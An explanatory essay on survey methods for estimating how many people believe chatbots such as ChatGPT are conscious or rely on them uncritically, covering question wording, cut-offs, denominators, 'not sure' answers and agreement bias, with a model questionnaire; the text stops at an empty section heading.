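# How to measure how many people think chatbots have minds, or rely on them uncritically

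## What is being counted, and how far the published figures disagree

Researchers usually use surveys to measure how many people think that chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT that converse in ordinary language, have minds. Four results from the United States vary widely. Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports that 17% of adults in November 2026 said that some current AI is sentient. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025), by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, reports that 67% of respondents in 2023 and 57% in 2024 gave ChatGPT some possibility of being conscious. In a May 2024 survey for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, the median adult put the chance that AI systems have subjective experience at 5%.

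Sampling error cannot explain the forty-point gap between 17 and 57 percent, since Sentience Institute gives a margin of error of about three points either way. Much of the gap arises because the researchers counted different things under similar names.

### The terms

Most of these researchers call a being conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. Someone who touches a hot pan pulls their hand away and also feels the burn. A thermostat responds to heat too, but few people think it feels the heat.

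Sentience is narrower than consciousness. It is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as a hot bath or a toothache. In *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, Peters (2026) gives the example of looking at a white wall, which need not be pleasant or unpleasant. A creature with only experiences of that kind would be conscious without being sentient. Few people distinguish the two words in daily life, so a researcher who asks about one may get answers about the other. Dreksler and colleagues used "subjective experience" to cover both and gave their respondents a definition that mentioned seeing and hearing as well as pleasure and pain.

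Mind attribution means judging that something has mental states, whether or not it has them. A dog owner who decides that the dog feels guilty about chewing the sofa is attributing a mind, even if dogs feel no guilt. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built ELIZA, often considered the first chatbot, watched users readily credit it with understanding and in 1976 called this "powerful delusional thinking". *AI models as consciousness attributors* begins by distinguishing whether a system is conscious from whether people ascribe consciousness to it, because the cues that sway human judgement may not match what would make a system conscious. Opinion surveys measure only what people ascribe, so even a 90% yes would not help settle whether the system is conscious.

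*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) found that people judge minds on two dimensions rather than one. Visitors to a website compared thirteen characters two at a time, among them a baby, a frog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey covered one capacity or personal judgement, such as which character was more able to feel pain or which the respondent liked more. Using 2,399 completed surveys, the researchers looked for capacities whose ratings rose and fell together across the characters. The eighteen capacities fell into two groups. The first, which the researchers named Experience, included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, joy and consciousness. The second, Agency, included memory, planning, self-control and thought. Respondents rated God high on Agency and low on Experience.

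Colombatto and colleagues found much the same split for ChatGPT and called the second dimension intelligence, the name used from here on. Their 410 participants rated the chatbot on twenty mental states, each from 1 to 100. The ten intelligence states averaged 59 and the ten experience states averaged 12. A user credits the chatbot with intelligence by thinking it remembered a birthday, and with experience by thinking it was pleased about the birthday. Survey respondents asked whether a chatbot "has a mind" could answer about either dimension, and the two averages suggest that their answers could differ greatly depending on which they choose. Asking whether it is "conscious" does not fully remove the ambiguity, because in the same data ratings of consciousness rose mainly with ratings of experience but also, to some extent, with ratings of intelligence.

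Trust and reliance also need to be distinguished. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a chatbot's output is good, while reliance is a behaviour, acting on that output. Someone who thinks a chatbot writes sound recipes but never cooks one trusts it without relying on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, observes that a person may also think little of a system and still have to use it. An employee whose company has replaced its help desk with a chatbot is in that position.

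Trust and reliance tend to go together. Colombatto and colleagues found that participants who said they trusted ChatGPT more on a quiz also took advice attributed to it more often, with a correlation of 0.58 (zero means no relation and one a perfect match). But people who rated ChatGPT as more conscious said they trusted it more in general and took its advice slightly less often. A researcher who had only the trust ratings would have wrongly concluded that people who believed more strongly in ChatGPT's consciousness deferred to it more on this task.

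Uncritical reliance is acting on a chatbot's output without a check that the stakes and the risk of error called for. A parent who lets a chatbot set the dose of a child's medicine without reading the label relies on it uncritically, even if the dose turns out to be right. Letting a chatbot pick tonight's film is also reliance, but it isn't uncritical, because the choice needs no check. Much of the research literature uses a related term, overreliance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces overreliance to two failings, adopting an output that is wrong and delegating a task that one should not delegate. The paper mentions lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations that a language model had made up, and both terms apply to them. A lawyer who filed six unchecked citations that happened to be real would also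 have relied uncritically. An experimenter who counts only accepted errors would miss that second case, which becomes the more common of the two as chatbots get more accurate.

### Three quantities that headline writers confuse

A published percentage about chatbots and minds may be the share of people who hold a belief, the average probability that people assign to it, or the share who behave in a certain way. In an invented example of how much these figures can differ, ten people each state the chance that a certain chatbot is conscious, and an observer notes whether they apologise after being rude to it.

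| Respondent | Chance that the chatbot is conscious | Apologises to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0% | no |
| B | 0% | yes |
| C | 0% | no |
| D | 0% | yes |
| E | 5% | no |
| F | 5% | no |
| G | 10% | yes |
| H | 20% | no |
| I | 60% | no |
| J | 90% | yes |

Two of the ten, I and J, think the chatbot is more likely than not to be conscious, so the share of believers is 20%. The median probability is 5%, and the share who apologise is 40%. All three figures are correct and describe the same ten people with the same views.

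The first two leave more room for confusion. If "believer" means anyone who does not rule consciousness out, the share is 60%, since E to J all gave a figure above zero. The mean probability is 19%, well above the median, because I and J pull it up. Real answers are skewed in the same way. The public sample of Dreksler and colleagues had a median of 5% and a mean of 16%. In the 2024 survey by Colombatto and colleagues, a majority allowed some possibility of consciousness, but the median rating was 6 on a scale from 1 to 100.

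Writers of headlines and press releases can easily change "does not rule it out" to "believes it". When Colombatto and Fleming published the 2023 survey, the University of Waterloo announced that two-thirds of people surveyed think ChatGPT and similar tools have "some degree of consciousness", and quoted Colombatto as saying that "for most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality". Among the invented ten, that description would include E, F, G and H, though each of them thinks the chatbot is probably not conscious. Readers can also err in the other direction, by taking a median of 5% to mean that one person in twenty believes. That median is compatible with no believers at all, or with almost half the population being certain.

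The apologies do not match either measure. B and D apologise although they put the chance at zero, while person I puts it at 60% and does not apologise. Peters notes that someone may sincerely deny that chatbots are conscious and still feel guilty after insulting one. An observer cannot tell from the apology whether B and D are just polite or half believe something they would deny.

### A share of whom, or of what

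Percentages about chatbots usually have one of four denominators: all adults, chatbot users, heavy users or conversations. Changing the denominator can change a figure severalfold.

Among Americans who ever get news from chatbots, 57% say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes, according to *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026), published by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. The figure excludes people who never get news that way, so it does not mean that 57% of all Americans say this. Another Pew article, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026), reports that most people who use chatbots for election information have asked about candidates or issues. Those users are 8% of adults, so "most" here means between 4% and 8% of all adults.

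Converting a share of chatbot users into a share of all adults requires an estimate of how many adults use chatbots, and published estimates differ. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), an Elon University poll, found that 39% of people who use large language models (the technology behind chatbots) say they are growing overly dependent on them for answers. The same poll found that 65% of adults had used one in the past week. Multiplying the two gives about 25% of all adults. But Pew found that 49% of adults used chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). Using Pew's figure lowers the result to about 19%. Both results are approximate because the pollsters may have defined "users" differently.

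Growth in use also makes trends hard to interpret. Suppose that 30% of users rely on chatbots uncritically when a third of adults use them, and that the figure falls to 24% once half of adults do. A headline about users would report a decline, even though the share of all adults who rely on chatbots uncritically would have risen from 10% to 12%.

Journalists sometimes mistake which group a percentage describes. The 67% comes from a 2023 survey of 300 US residents. The researchers asked participants how often they used ChatGPT, but the 67% describes the whole sample. Live Science's headline, *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, presented it as a finding about users. Futurism's article, *For most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality*, opened with "ChatGPT's most active users". The mistake may have come from the study's finding that people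 who used ChatGPT more attributed more consciousness to it.

Conversations are the most misleading denominator, because a few people can produce most of them. Suppose ninety users have one conversation a week each and ten have fifty each. If the ten always treat the chatbot as a conscious friend and the ninety never do, the pattern appears in 10% of users but 85% of conversations (500 out of 590). The share of conversations can also understate the share of users. If every user has a hundred conversations and treats the chatbot this way in one of them, the pattern appears in 1% of conversations but 100% of users.

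Experiments on reliance can measure how often people accept a chatbot's answers without showing how many people rely on it. In an experiment by Colombatto and colleagues, participants answered forty questions about the populations of countries, saw an answer labelled as ChatGPT's after each one, and could then change their own. When the two answers conflicted, participants switched 58% of the time. Conflicts came up on only 39% of the questions, so participants switched on roughly 22% of all questions. Neither 58% nor 22% is a share of people. The 58% average could mean that everyone switched a little more than half the time, or that 58% of participants always switched and the rest never did.

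### Where the errors come in

Even after researchers settle on a quantity and a denominator, their estimate can go wrong at five points, listed here in the order they arise in a study.

Published figures disagree partly because the survey questions differ. "Is any AI that exists today sentient?" and "How far is ChatGPT capable of conscious experience?" differ in the system and mental state they cover and in the form of answer they call for. Respondents and researchers may also misinterpret each other. A respondent may take "conscious" to mean clever or responsive, and a researcher may take a yes for a belief when it was a figure of speech, play or a show of loyalty to an online community. Peters distinguishes ten attitudes that the same sentence could express, several of which are not beliefs.

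The figures also depend on who could take part, who agreed to, and who paid attention. Colombatto and colleagues recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and excluded 82 who failed too many attention checks. Respondents may also be less than candid. A man who talks to a companion chatbot every night may not want to tell an interviewer that he thinks it loves him, and a student may play down how much of an essay came from a chatbot. Respondents can also lean towards saying yes if they think the researcher expects it.

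The last source of error is inference from behaviour. Researchers who study forum posts, conversation logs or choices in an experiment, instead of asking people questions, avoid some of the problem of people not answering candidly, but they have to guess what the behaviour means. A participant who accepts a chatbot's figure for the population of Colombia may be gullible, or may reasonably think it matters little whether the figure is right.

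Recruiting more people reduces only the error that comes from chance in drawing the sample. The margin of error covers only that kind of error, so a survey of a hundred thousand people with a badly worded question would have a very small margin of error and still give a wrong answer.

### Who uses the estimates

Dreksler and colleagues write that policymakers, developers, researchers and civil society groups will have to work amid public disagreement about AI and subjective experience. The difference between 17% and 57% matters to them because it amounts to more than 100 million US adults.

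A wrong estimate of how many people believe chatbots have minds could mislead a legislator who is considering whether companion apps must remind users that they are talking to a program. If the estimate is too high, the law burdens many people who were never confused, and politicians may start to treat the legal protection of chatbots as a popular cause when it has few committed supporters. If it is too low, people who have grown attached to a chatbot under a false impression get no help, and courts and parliaments may have to decide what chatbots are owed before they are prepared to. Peters expects that people who are convinced that chatbots are conscious, and who equate consciousness with feeling pleasure and pain, may want them protected from harm.

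A developer faces a similar choice over reliance. Warnings and extra confirmation steps can make people check more, but they also slow down everyone who was already checking. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people who ignore accurate recommendations lose the benefit of them, so a company that overestimates uncritical reliance and adds too many warnings could do harm. If it underestimates the problem and adds too few, more lawyers could file invented citations in court without realizing it.

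Researchers who rely on a wrong figure will also misjudge how many people they need to screen. To find 200 adults who firmly believe that a chatbot is conscious, a team would need to screen about 1,200 if the true share were 17%, and 10,000 if it were 2%.

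## Wording the question and choosing the cut-off

Anyone writing a survey question about whether chatbots are conscious has to decide which system to name, which word to use for the mental state, whether to define that word, and which answers to offer. If the answers are numbers, the researcher also has to choose a cut-off above which a respondent counts as a believer. Some of these decisions can halve or double the reported share of believers, even if respondents' opinions stay the same.

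### Which AI the question names

In a 2023 survey, the same people said yes twice as often about AI in general as about ChatGPT. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, asked 1,099 US adults whether any robots or AIs that existed that year were sentient, and also whether ChatGPT was. Their survey was a supplement to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which has followed US opinion since 2021. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024), in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, give the answers:

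| Answer | Any current robot or AI | ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 20% | 10% |
| No | 43% | 53% |
| Not sure | 37% | 36% |

(The ChatGPT column adds up to 99% because of rounding.)

ChatGPT existed in 2023, so anyone who thought it was sentient should also have said yes to the general question. But someone could think that another AI was sentient without thinking ChatGPT was. The ten-point gap means that at least one respondent in ten said yes about AI in general but "no" or "not sure" about ChatGPT, the best-known chatbot. These respondents made up at least half of those who said that a sentient AI exists.

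Some respondents may have been thinking of something quite unlike a chatbot. Respondents had read a definition of "robots/AIs" as "intelligent entities built by humans", with robots and virtual copies of human brains among the examples. It is easier to say yes when picturing a humanoid robot or a copied brain than when picturing a text box. Others may have suspected that a company or an army has a secret AI in a laboratory. People who had used ChatGPT had also seen it make mistakes, which they could not have seen in an imagined machine.

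A respondent can also consistently say yes to the general question and no about every system on the list, because small probabilities add up. If someone gives each of seven systems a 10% chance of being sentient and treats the seven as independent, the chance that at least one is sentient is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. Few people do this calculation in their heads, and the chances are not really independent, since a reason to doubt that one language model is sentient usually applies to the next. Still, a word like "any" lets people say yes without having a particular machine in mind.

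The survey had no question about which AI respondents had in mind, so nobody can tell how much each of these explanations contributed. Regardless, the 20% is a poor estimate of how many people think a chatbot is sentient. The same caution applies to the 17% from November 2025, which was also about AI in general.

Naming a product also makes answers harder to compare over time. Anthis and colleagues mostly avoided naming particular systems in the main AIMS survey because they wanted to repeat the questions for years, and a system that was well known in 2021, such as GPT-3, might mean nothing to later respondents. The name "ChatGPT" has stayed familiar for longer, but OpenAI has replaced the model behind it many times, so people who rate "ChatGPT" in 2023 and in 2026 are rating different software. This problem is worse for "any AI that currently exists", because that phrase covers the whole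 changing field. A researcher who wants to know about chatbots can ask about a named one and about "the chatbot you use most", and record which one that is.

### Which word to use, and whether to define it

Questionnaires variously use "conscious", "sentient", "has feelings", "self-aware" and "has subjective experience". Respondents do not treat these as synonyms. When Colombatto and colleagues asked people to rate ChatGPT, the same people on the same day gave conscious experience an average of 21.5 out of 100 and feelings such as fear and happiness an average of 12. The comparison is rough because the labels at the ends of the two scales differed a little. Some of the gap probably comes from respondents who take "conscious" to mean something like "clever", since their consciousness ratings also rose with their ratings of intelligence.

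"Self-aware" is a worse choice of wording. Pauketat and colleagues asked respondents how much current large language models have each of fourteen capacities, then grouped the capacities whose ratings moved together. This produced one group for thinking and getting on with people, one for self-direction (seeking power, having one's own motives) and one for emotions and feelings. They measured how closely each capacity went with each group on a scale where 0 means no connection and values near 1 mean a close one. "Having feelings" scored 0.67 with the feelings group and no more than 0.25 with the others. "Self-awareness" scored 0.39 with thinking, 0.38 with self-direction and 0.25 with feelings. A person who calls a chatbot self-aware could therefore mean that it thinks, that it directs itself or that it has feelings.

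Being friendly to humans was closely associated with thinking analytically and almost unrelated to having feelings (0.02). Researchers therefore cannot use "is the chatbot friendly?" as a gentler way of asking whether it feels anything.

Everyone knows the phrase "has feelings", but it is too narrow for some purposes. Someone who thinks a chatbot sees the photographs people send it, but doesn't enjoy or mind them, would have to answer no despite thinking the chatbot is conscious.

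The obvious way to fix ambiguous words is to define them. The AIMS questionnaire shows what can happen otherwise, because Pauketat and colleagues deliberately left three terms undefined to see how people would respond: "artificial general intelligence", "human-level AI" and "superintelligence". Specialists mostly use the first two for much the same thing and the third for something well beyond both. Sentience Institute's *Americans More Alarmed about AI since ChatGPT* reports that the median respondent expected artificial general intelligence in two years and the other two in five. Taken literally, the public expected AI to reach and surpass human level at the same time, three years after becoming generally intelligent. The medians exclude people who answered "never", so they come from slightly different groups, but that hardly explains the odd sequence. Respondents were more likely reacting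 to the sound of the words.

The AIMS researchers defined sentience as "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering", and repeated the definition on the relevant pages. Dreksler and colleagues used a broader definition of subjective experience, which also includes seeing and hearing. Someone who thinks a chatbot sees photographs but feels nothing good or bad about them would say yes under the broader definition and no under the AIMS one. The mention of suffering in the AIMS definition may also make people reluctant to say yes, because they would then have to consider whether they have been cruel.

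Seeing and hearing are difficult for a different reason: people already say that phones see faces and that smart speakers hear their names. A respondent could read the definition by Dreksler and colleagues carefully and still say yes because a computer can process a picture. An example of something that detects without experiencing, such as a smoke alarm, would help.

Defining the term also changes what the survey measures, from how many people are willing to apply the ordinary word to chatbots to how many think chatbots meet the researcher's concept. A journalist who wants to know how many people would say "my chatbot is conscious" in ordinary conversation needs the version without a definition. The 67% figure comes from a study whose researchers, Live Science reported, thought non-experts did not understand consciousness the way a neuroscientist or psychologist would. If that is right,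 readers should be cautious about treating the figure as the public's answer to the philosophers' question.

### What a rating of 2 means

The 67% in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2024) is the share of 300 respondents surveyed in 2023 who rated ChatGPT above the lowest point on a scale of conscious experience.

Colombatto and colleagues used such a scale again in 2024, with 1 meaning that ChatGPT "clearly does not have conscious experiences" and 100 meaning that it clearly does. Of the 410 participants, 175 (43%) chose 1. The researchers described the other 57% as a majority who attributed "some possibility" of consciousness to ChatGPT. This was a side result, as they had collected the ratings to see whether they were related to taking ChatGPT's advice. That analysis used the whole scale, so it needed no cut-off.

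The whole sample had a mean rating of 21.5 and a median of 6. Since 43% answered 1, the other 57% must have averaged about 37, which is still on the "does not" side of the midpoint.

A researcher who set the cut-off higher would therefore have reported a lower figure. Colombatto and colleagues have posted their raw data openly, so anyone can count the exact shares, but the published summary already narrows them down. If 45% of participants had rated ChatGPT above 50, for instance, their ratings alone would have added at least 23 points to the mean (45% of 51), which is more than the whole mean of 21.5. So the share above 50 must be smaller than 45%. The same kind of calculation, using also the median and the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the ratings spread, here 27.7), gives a possible range for each cut-off:

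| Ratings that count as belief | Share of participants |
| --- | --- |
| Above 1 | 57% |
| Above 6 | 50% at most |
| Above 25 | 13% to 50% |
| Above 50 | 4% to 35% |
| Above 75 | 0% to 19% |

The ranges are wide, but they rule out a majority who think ChatGPT is probably conscious. The share of this sample who put it in the upper half of the scale could be anywhere from one in twenty-five to about one in three.

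The first two rows differ because of the people who gave ratings from 2 to 6. At least 30 people did, because half the sample, 205 people, gave a 6 or less and only 175 gave a 1. A rating from 2 to 6 has at least three possible explanations.

A participant who rates ChatGPT at 2 might believe that it is very slightly conscious, perhaps as an insect might be. Or the participant might be almost certain that it is not conscious but find "clearly does not" too strong for a matter on which experts disagree. A rating of 2 is a sensible way to express that doubt. Or the participant might have meant to choose 1 and stopped a point short, which is easy to do on a hundred-point slider.

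The scale's numbers can stand for degrees of consciousness or degrees of confidence, so the same answer can mean different things. A 50, for example, could come from someone who thinks ChatGPT is about half as conscious as a person, someone who thinks the odds are even, or someone who has no idea and chose the middle. Researchers have to ask two separate questions to distinguish degree from confidence. They can deal with slips by people who mean to answer zero fairly easily, by putting a separate button for "no chance at all" next to the scale.

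"Some possibility" is still an accurate description of the 57% and the 67%, but the phrase can get lost when others report the results. The headline of the University of Waterloo's press release *Is AI conscious?* (2024) continued "Most people say yes". Research papers can lose the phrase too. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, which compares how people judge animals and AI, cites Colombatto and Fleming for the finding that most US participants attributed "at least some form of phenomenal consciousness" to language models, which changes a possibility of consciousness into a form of it. Someone who reads only that wording can't tell that the majority includes people who rated ChatGPT at 2.

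Tasks that come before the question may also affect the answers. In 2024, participants who had already done the advice task gave an average consciousness rating of 24, against 19 for those who did the ratings first. The evidence for a real difference is weak. The result was just significant on a conventional test, but a Bayesian test, which compares how well the data fit a difference with how well they fit no difference, did not favour a difference. Shuffling the order of the tasks, as Colombatto and colleagues did, lets researchers check for such an effect.

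### Asking for a probability

Dreksler and colleagues avoided the confusion between degree and confidence by asking how likely it was that AI systems had subjective experience. They put the same questions to 825 US adults and to 582 AI researchers who had published at major conferences in the field. For the time of the survey, May 2024, the answers were:

| Group | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
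| US public | 5% | 16% |
| AI researchers | 1% | 12% |

The median researcher gave it almost no chance, but the mean for researchers is twelve times the median because a minority gave large numbers. Reporting only the means would make the two groups look much alike, while the medians alone would hide that minority.

Asking for a probability provides a natural cut-off at 50%, because anyone who gives a higher number thinks that AI systems with subjective experience are more likely than not to exist already. By the method used for ChatGPT's ratings, the share of the public above 50% is between 1% and 29%. For AI researchers, the upper limit is about 23%.

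Those shares, like the 20% in the AIMS supplement, are about AI systems in general. They also come from a question that is harder to answer than a yes-or-no one, because many people are not used to putting numbers on their opinions. Some write 50% when they mean they don't know.

The form of a probability question can affect the answers a good deal. Dreksler and colleagues asked about the future chance of AI with subjective experience, showing each respondent one of two versions of the question. In one version, they named a date and asked for a probability. For 2100, the median member of the public answered 60%. In the other, they named a probability and asked for a year. For a 90% chance, the median answer from the public was 2075. These two answers are inconsistent, since a chance that has reached 90% by 2075 cannot be 60% in 2100.

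The researchers say the likely reason is that people who had to name a year could not answer "never". In a separate question, the median member of the public gave a 25% chance that AI systems would never have subjective experience. Somebody with that view thinks the chance will never reach 90%, but the form required a year. The problem seems to be confined to high probabilities, because the researchers found no significant difference between the versions when they compared the midpoints of curves fitted to each respondent's answers. A survey about present-day chatbots has the same weakness if it leaves out an answer that many respondents would have given.

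### What to do with "not sure"

Many people choose "not sure" when researchers offer it. In the AIMS supplement, 37% chose it for AI in general and 36% for ChatGPT. For ChatGPT, "not sure" was more than three times as common as "yes", so how researchers treat the "not sure" answers affects the result more than the "yes" answers do.

| Treatment of "not sure" | Any current robot or AI | ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
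| Count them as non-believers | 20% | 10% |
| Leave them out | 32% | 16% |
| Count everyone who did not say no | 57% | 46% |

All three rows come from the same answers. The first is what most readers will assume a percentage means. The second has an unstated change of denominator, from all adults to adults with an opinion. It would be right if the undecided, once pressed, split in the same proportion as everyone else, but there is no particular reason to expect that. The third resembles the "some possibility" figures. On the scales that Colombatto and her co-authors used, an unsure person has to pick a number, and most of the numbers are above 1. Much of the gap between 10% and 67%, two results for the same chatbot in the same year, may therefore come from people who would have ticked "not sure" if they could. The samples and wording also differed, so we can't tell from these two results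 how much of the gap those people explain.

A single report can mix these treatments. Pauketat and colleagues calculated percentages for yes-or-no questions from all respondents, but for agree-or-disagree statements they included only respondents who had an opinion. The 20% who said that some AI is sentient is therefore a share of everyone, while the 63% who supported a ban on AI smarter than humans is a share of those who took a side. They explain this in the notes to their results, but the two percentages appear close together in Sentience Institute's press release, where a reader could easily compare them as if they had the same base.

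People also tick "not sure" for different reasons. Some have never thought about it, and some don't know what "sentient" means even with the definition in front of them. Others have thought about it and find the arguments evenly balanced, or believe that nobody could know. Dreksler and colleagues asked how likely it was that people would be able to tell if an AI system had subjective experience, and the median answer was only 60% in both groups. A respondent who thinks that humans might never find out has a good reason to say "not sure", and it would be wrong to describe them as having no opinion.

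Keeping the "not sure" option and following it up works better than leaving it out, because people with no opinion invent one when the option is missing. The researcher can ask those who say "not sure" which way they lean, with "neither way" as a permitted answer, and then ask for the reason. The headline figure can still count only the people who said yes at first, with those who lean towards yes reported separately.

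### Agreement bias

Some respondents answer "yes" or "agree" to almost any statement, a tendency survey researchers call agreement bias or acquiescence. They may do this out of politeness or haste, or because they assume a researcher would not ask about an idea unless it had some truth to it. The bias matters most for rare beliefs, because a small group of habitual agreers can outnumber the people who really hold the belief.

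In an invented population of 100 people, ten believe that ChatGPT is conscious, sixty believe that it isn't, twenty-two are unsure and eight agree with any statement put to them. Their answers depend on which way round the statement goes:

| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "ChatGPT is conscious" | 18 | 60 | 22 |
| "ChatGPT is not conscious" | 68 | 10 | 22 |

A researcher who used only the positive statement would report 18% believers, almost double the true figure. Using only the negative statement, the researcher would count the ten who disagree and get the correct figure. If a random half of the sample answers each version, the researcher can subtract one estimate from the other, and the eight-point difference is the share who agree with any statement. In practice, few people agree every time, and some misread a statement containing "not", which would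 also create a difference between the versions.

The AIMS supplement gives some idea of how large the bias could have been there. In it, 10% of respondents said yes about ChatGPT, so at most 10% can have been people who say yes to everything. Such people could account for every yes about ChatGPT and half of those about AI in general. Nothing suggests that this extreme case is true, but the published percentages cannot rule it out.

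Pauketat and colleagues did include questions that help identify people who say yes regardless of content. One statement was in favour of government regulation that slows down AI development and another was against it, so a person who agreed with both was probably not paying attention to the content. They also asked whether respondents had heard of certain names in connection with AI, three of which ("Talos Systems", "Amari" and "singular classifier") were decoys. A yes to one decoy can be an honest mistake, but a person who claims to recognise all three is probably saying yes out of habit. Researchers can check whether the yeses about ChatGPT come disproportionately from such people.

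It is simpler to avoid asking for agreement. A question such as "Which comes closer to your view: ChatGPT has experiences, or ChatGPT has no experiences?" lets people choose between two views instead of agreeing with one. Rating scales have a milder form of the bias. Colombatto and colleagues asked "To what extent do you think ChatGPT is capable of" each mental state. A participant could take this to imply that ChatGPT is capable of it to some extent, and might choose a rating slightly above 1 to be obliging.

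### A model set of questions

A survey needs only a few questions to address these problems. The set below is for adults in general and takes two or three minutes to answer.

Everyone first reads a short definition with examples on both sides: "Some things have experiences. It feels like something to taste coffee or to be in pain. A smoke alarm detects smoke, but most people think it feels nothing when it does so." The researcher then asks about a dog, a pocket calculator and ChatGPT, in random order:

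1. "Which comes closer to your view: it has experiences, or it has no experiences?" The answers are the two views and "not sure", and the two views swap places for half of the respondents.
2. For those who say "not sure": "Do you lean one way, or neither?" followed by "Is that because you haven't thought about it, because the arguments seem balanced, or because nobody could know?"
3. "How likely is it, from 0% to 100%, that it has experiences?" A separate button says "no chance at all".

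The survey also needs to test two wordings. A random half of the sample gets the questions above, and the other half gets "is conscious" and "is not conscious" instead, with no definition. The gap between the halves shows how much the wording affects the answers, and a reader who prefers one version can use the results from that half alone. The researcher needs about 200 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 10% and 20%.

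The dog and the calculator are included to show how each person uses the scale. Research on how people perceive minds has long used such comparisons. In *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (Stone, 2025), 529 people rated ChatGPT alongside other beings. They placed it below adults but above infants, animals and robots for thinking, and below everything except robots for experience. A score for ChatGPT alone would not have shown that people attribute less feeling to it than to animals.

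Four invented respondents illustrate what the comparison adds to the third question.

| Respondent | Dog | Calculator | ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K | 97% | 0% | 3% |
| L | 90% | 4% | 4% |
| M | 60% | 55% | 58% |
| N | 95% | 0% | 70% |

If any answer above zero counted as belief, all four would be believers. K has a slight doubt about ChatGPT in particular. L rates it no higher than a calculator and probably avoids the ends of scales. M's answer for ChatGPT is above 50%, but M rates a dog and a calculator almost the same, which suggests guessing, although a few philosophers sincerely hold that everything has some experience. Only N clearly thinks that ChatGPT has something that calculators lack.

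Comparisons can clarify people's answers, but they can also distort them. ChatGPT may seem colder next to a dog, or more alive next to a calculator, than it would alone. The random order partly evens this out, and researchers who can afford it can ask an additional group about ChatGPT only.

Researchers should state the cut-off in a public plan before they collect any answers, so that they cannot try several rules and publish the most striking result. A reasonable choice is to count people as believers if they say that ChatGPT has experiences, put the chance of this above 50%, and put it at least 20 points higher than for the calculator. The 20 points are arbitrary, and others would choose differently. Anthis and colleagues went further in 2021, when four researchers wrote down in advance the range in which they expected the results to fall for 82 of their 86 questions. The published report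 can give the share of believers at the planned cut-off first, followed by the shares who put the chance above 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%, so that readers who prefer a different cut-off can look up the result.

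## Checking whether a yes reflects a belief

Someone who ticks "it has experiences" and puts the chance at 80% may still not believe that a chatbot feels anything. They may mean only that it reacts to what people type. They may have had no opinion before they were asked, or they may be continuing a game of pretend they play with their chatbot. Researchers can check by asking people what they meant, repeating the question later, and comparing the answer with what else they say and do.

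### What people mean by "conscious"

Graziano and Christian, in *Consciousness*, asked 202 people from the United States and other, mainly Western, countries one open question: "In your own words, what is consciousness?" The most common answer was awareness, which 62% mentioned, while 34% mentioned understanding or thinking and 19% mentioned being awake or alert. Only 16% mentioned subjective feeling or experience, which is what most researchers in this field mean by the word.

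Someone who defines consciousness as awareness of one's surroundings has some reason to say that a chatbot is conscious, since its replies usually fit what the user wrote ten messages earlier. They can say so without believing that it feels anything. But Graziano and Christian warn that some people who wrote "awareness" may have meant experience and lacked the words for it, so the 16% is probably too low.

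Experimental philosophers, who test philosophical claims by asking ordinary people about specific cases, have studied the same problem with robots. Sytsma and Machery (2009), in *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, argued that philosophers and ordinary people think of experience very differently. Wyrwa (2022), in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, describes their best-known experiment. Participants read about a person or a simple robot, not shaped like a human, that had to find a red box and put it in front of a door. In one version the task went smoothly, and the researchers asked whether the person or robot "saw red". In the other, the box gave an electric shock, and they asked whether the person or robot "felt pain". Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("clearly no") to 7 ("clearly yes").

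Philosophers denied that the robot saw red or felt pain. Non-philosophers denied that it felt pain but were willing to say that it saw red. Most philosophers of mind group seeing red with feeling pain, because there is something it is like to do either. Sytsma and Machery concluded that ordinary people group mental states differently, according to whether they are pleasant or unpleasant. Bryce Huebner found a similar split with a robot that acted exactly like a human. According to Scientific American, people would say that it believed triangles have three sides, but not that it felt happy when it got what it wanted.

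Critics replied that ordinary people may have taken "saw red" to mean "detected red". Sytsma (2018) examines this reply in *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection*. One group of critics offered participants alternatives such as "detected" and "identified", and participants seemed to prefer them. But Wyrwa notes that the alternatives were not evenly structured or in random order. When Sytsma corrected this, people were still willing to say that the robot saw the colour. Sytsma and Ozdemir then replaced "see" and "feel" with "experience", and people still said that the robot experienced red but did not say it experienced pain.

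Wyrwa thinks none of this settles whether ordinary people have the philosophers' concept. A test of that would have to ask about many more mental states, such as hearing, smelling and imagining, along with some that philosophers consider non-conscious. Explaining the concept to participants first would not help, because they might just apply what they had learned. Wyrwa makes this criticism of Peressini's *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (2014), because Peressini told participants how to understand the word "experiencer".

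A pollster doesn't need to settle that dispute, because the robot result has held up, whatever it means. Many people will say that a box-moving machine sees, and even that it "experiences red", while denying that it feels pain. So if a survey asks whether a chatbot "has experiences", some of the people who say yes will probably think it feels nothing. The simplest remedy is to ask everyone who says yes whether the chatbot can feel pain or pleasure, and to report those who think it can separately from those who don't.

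### Playing along

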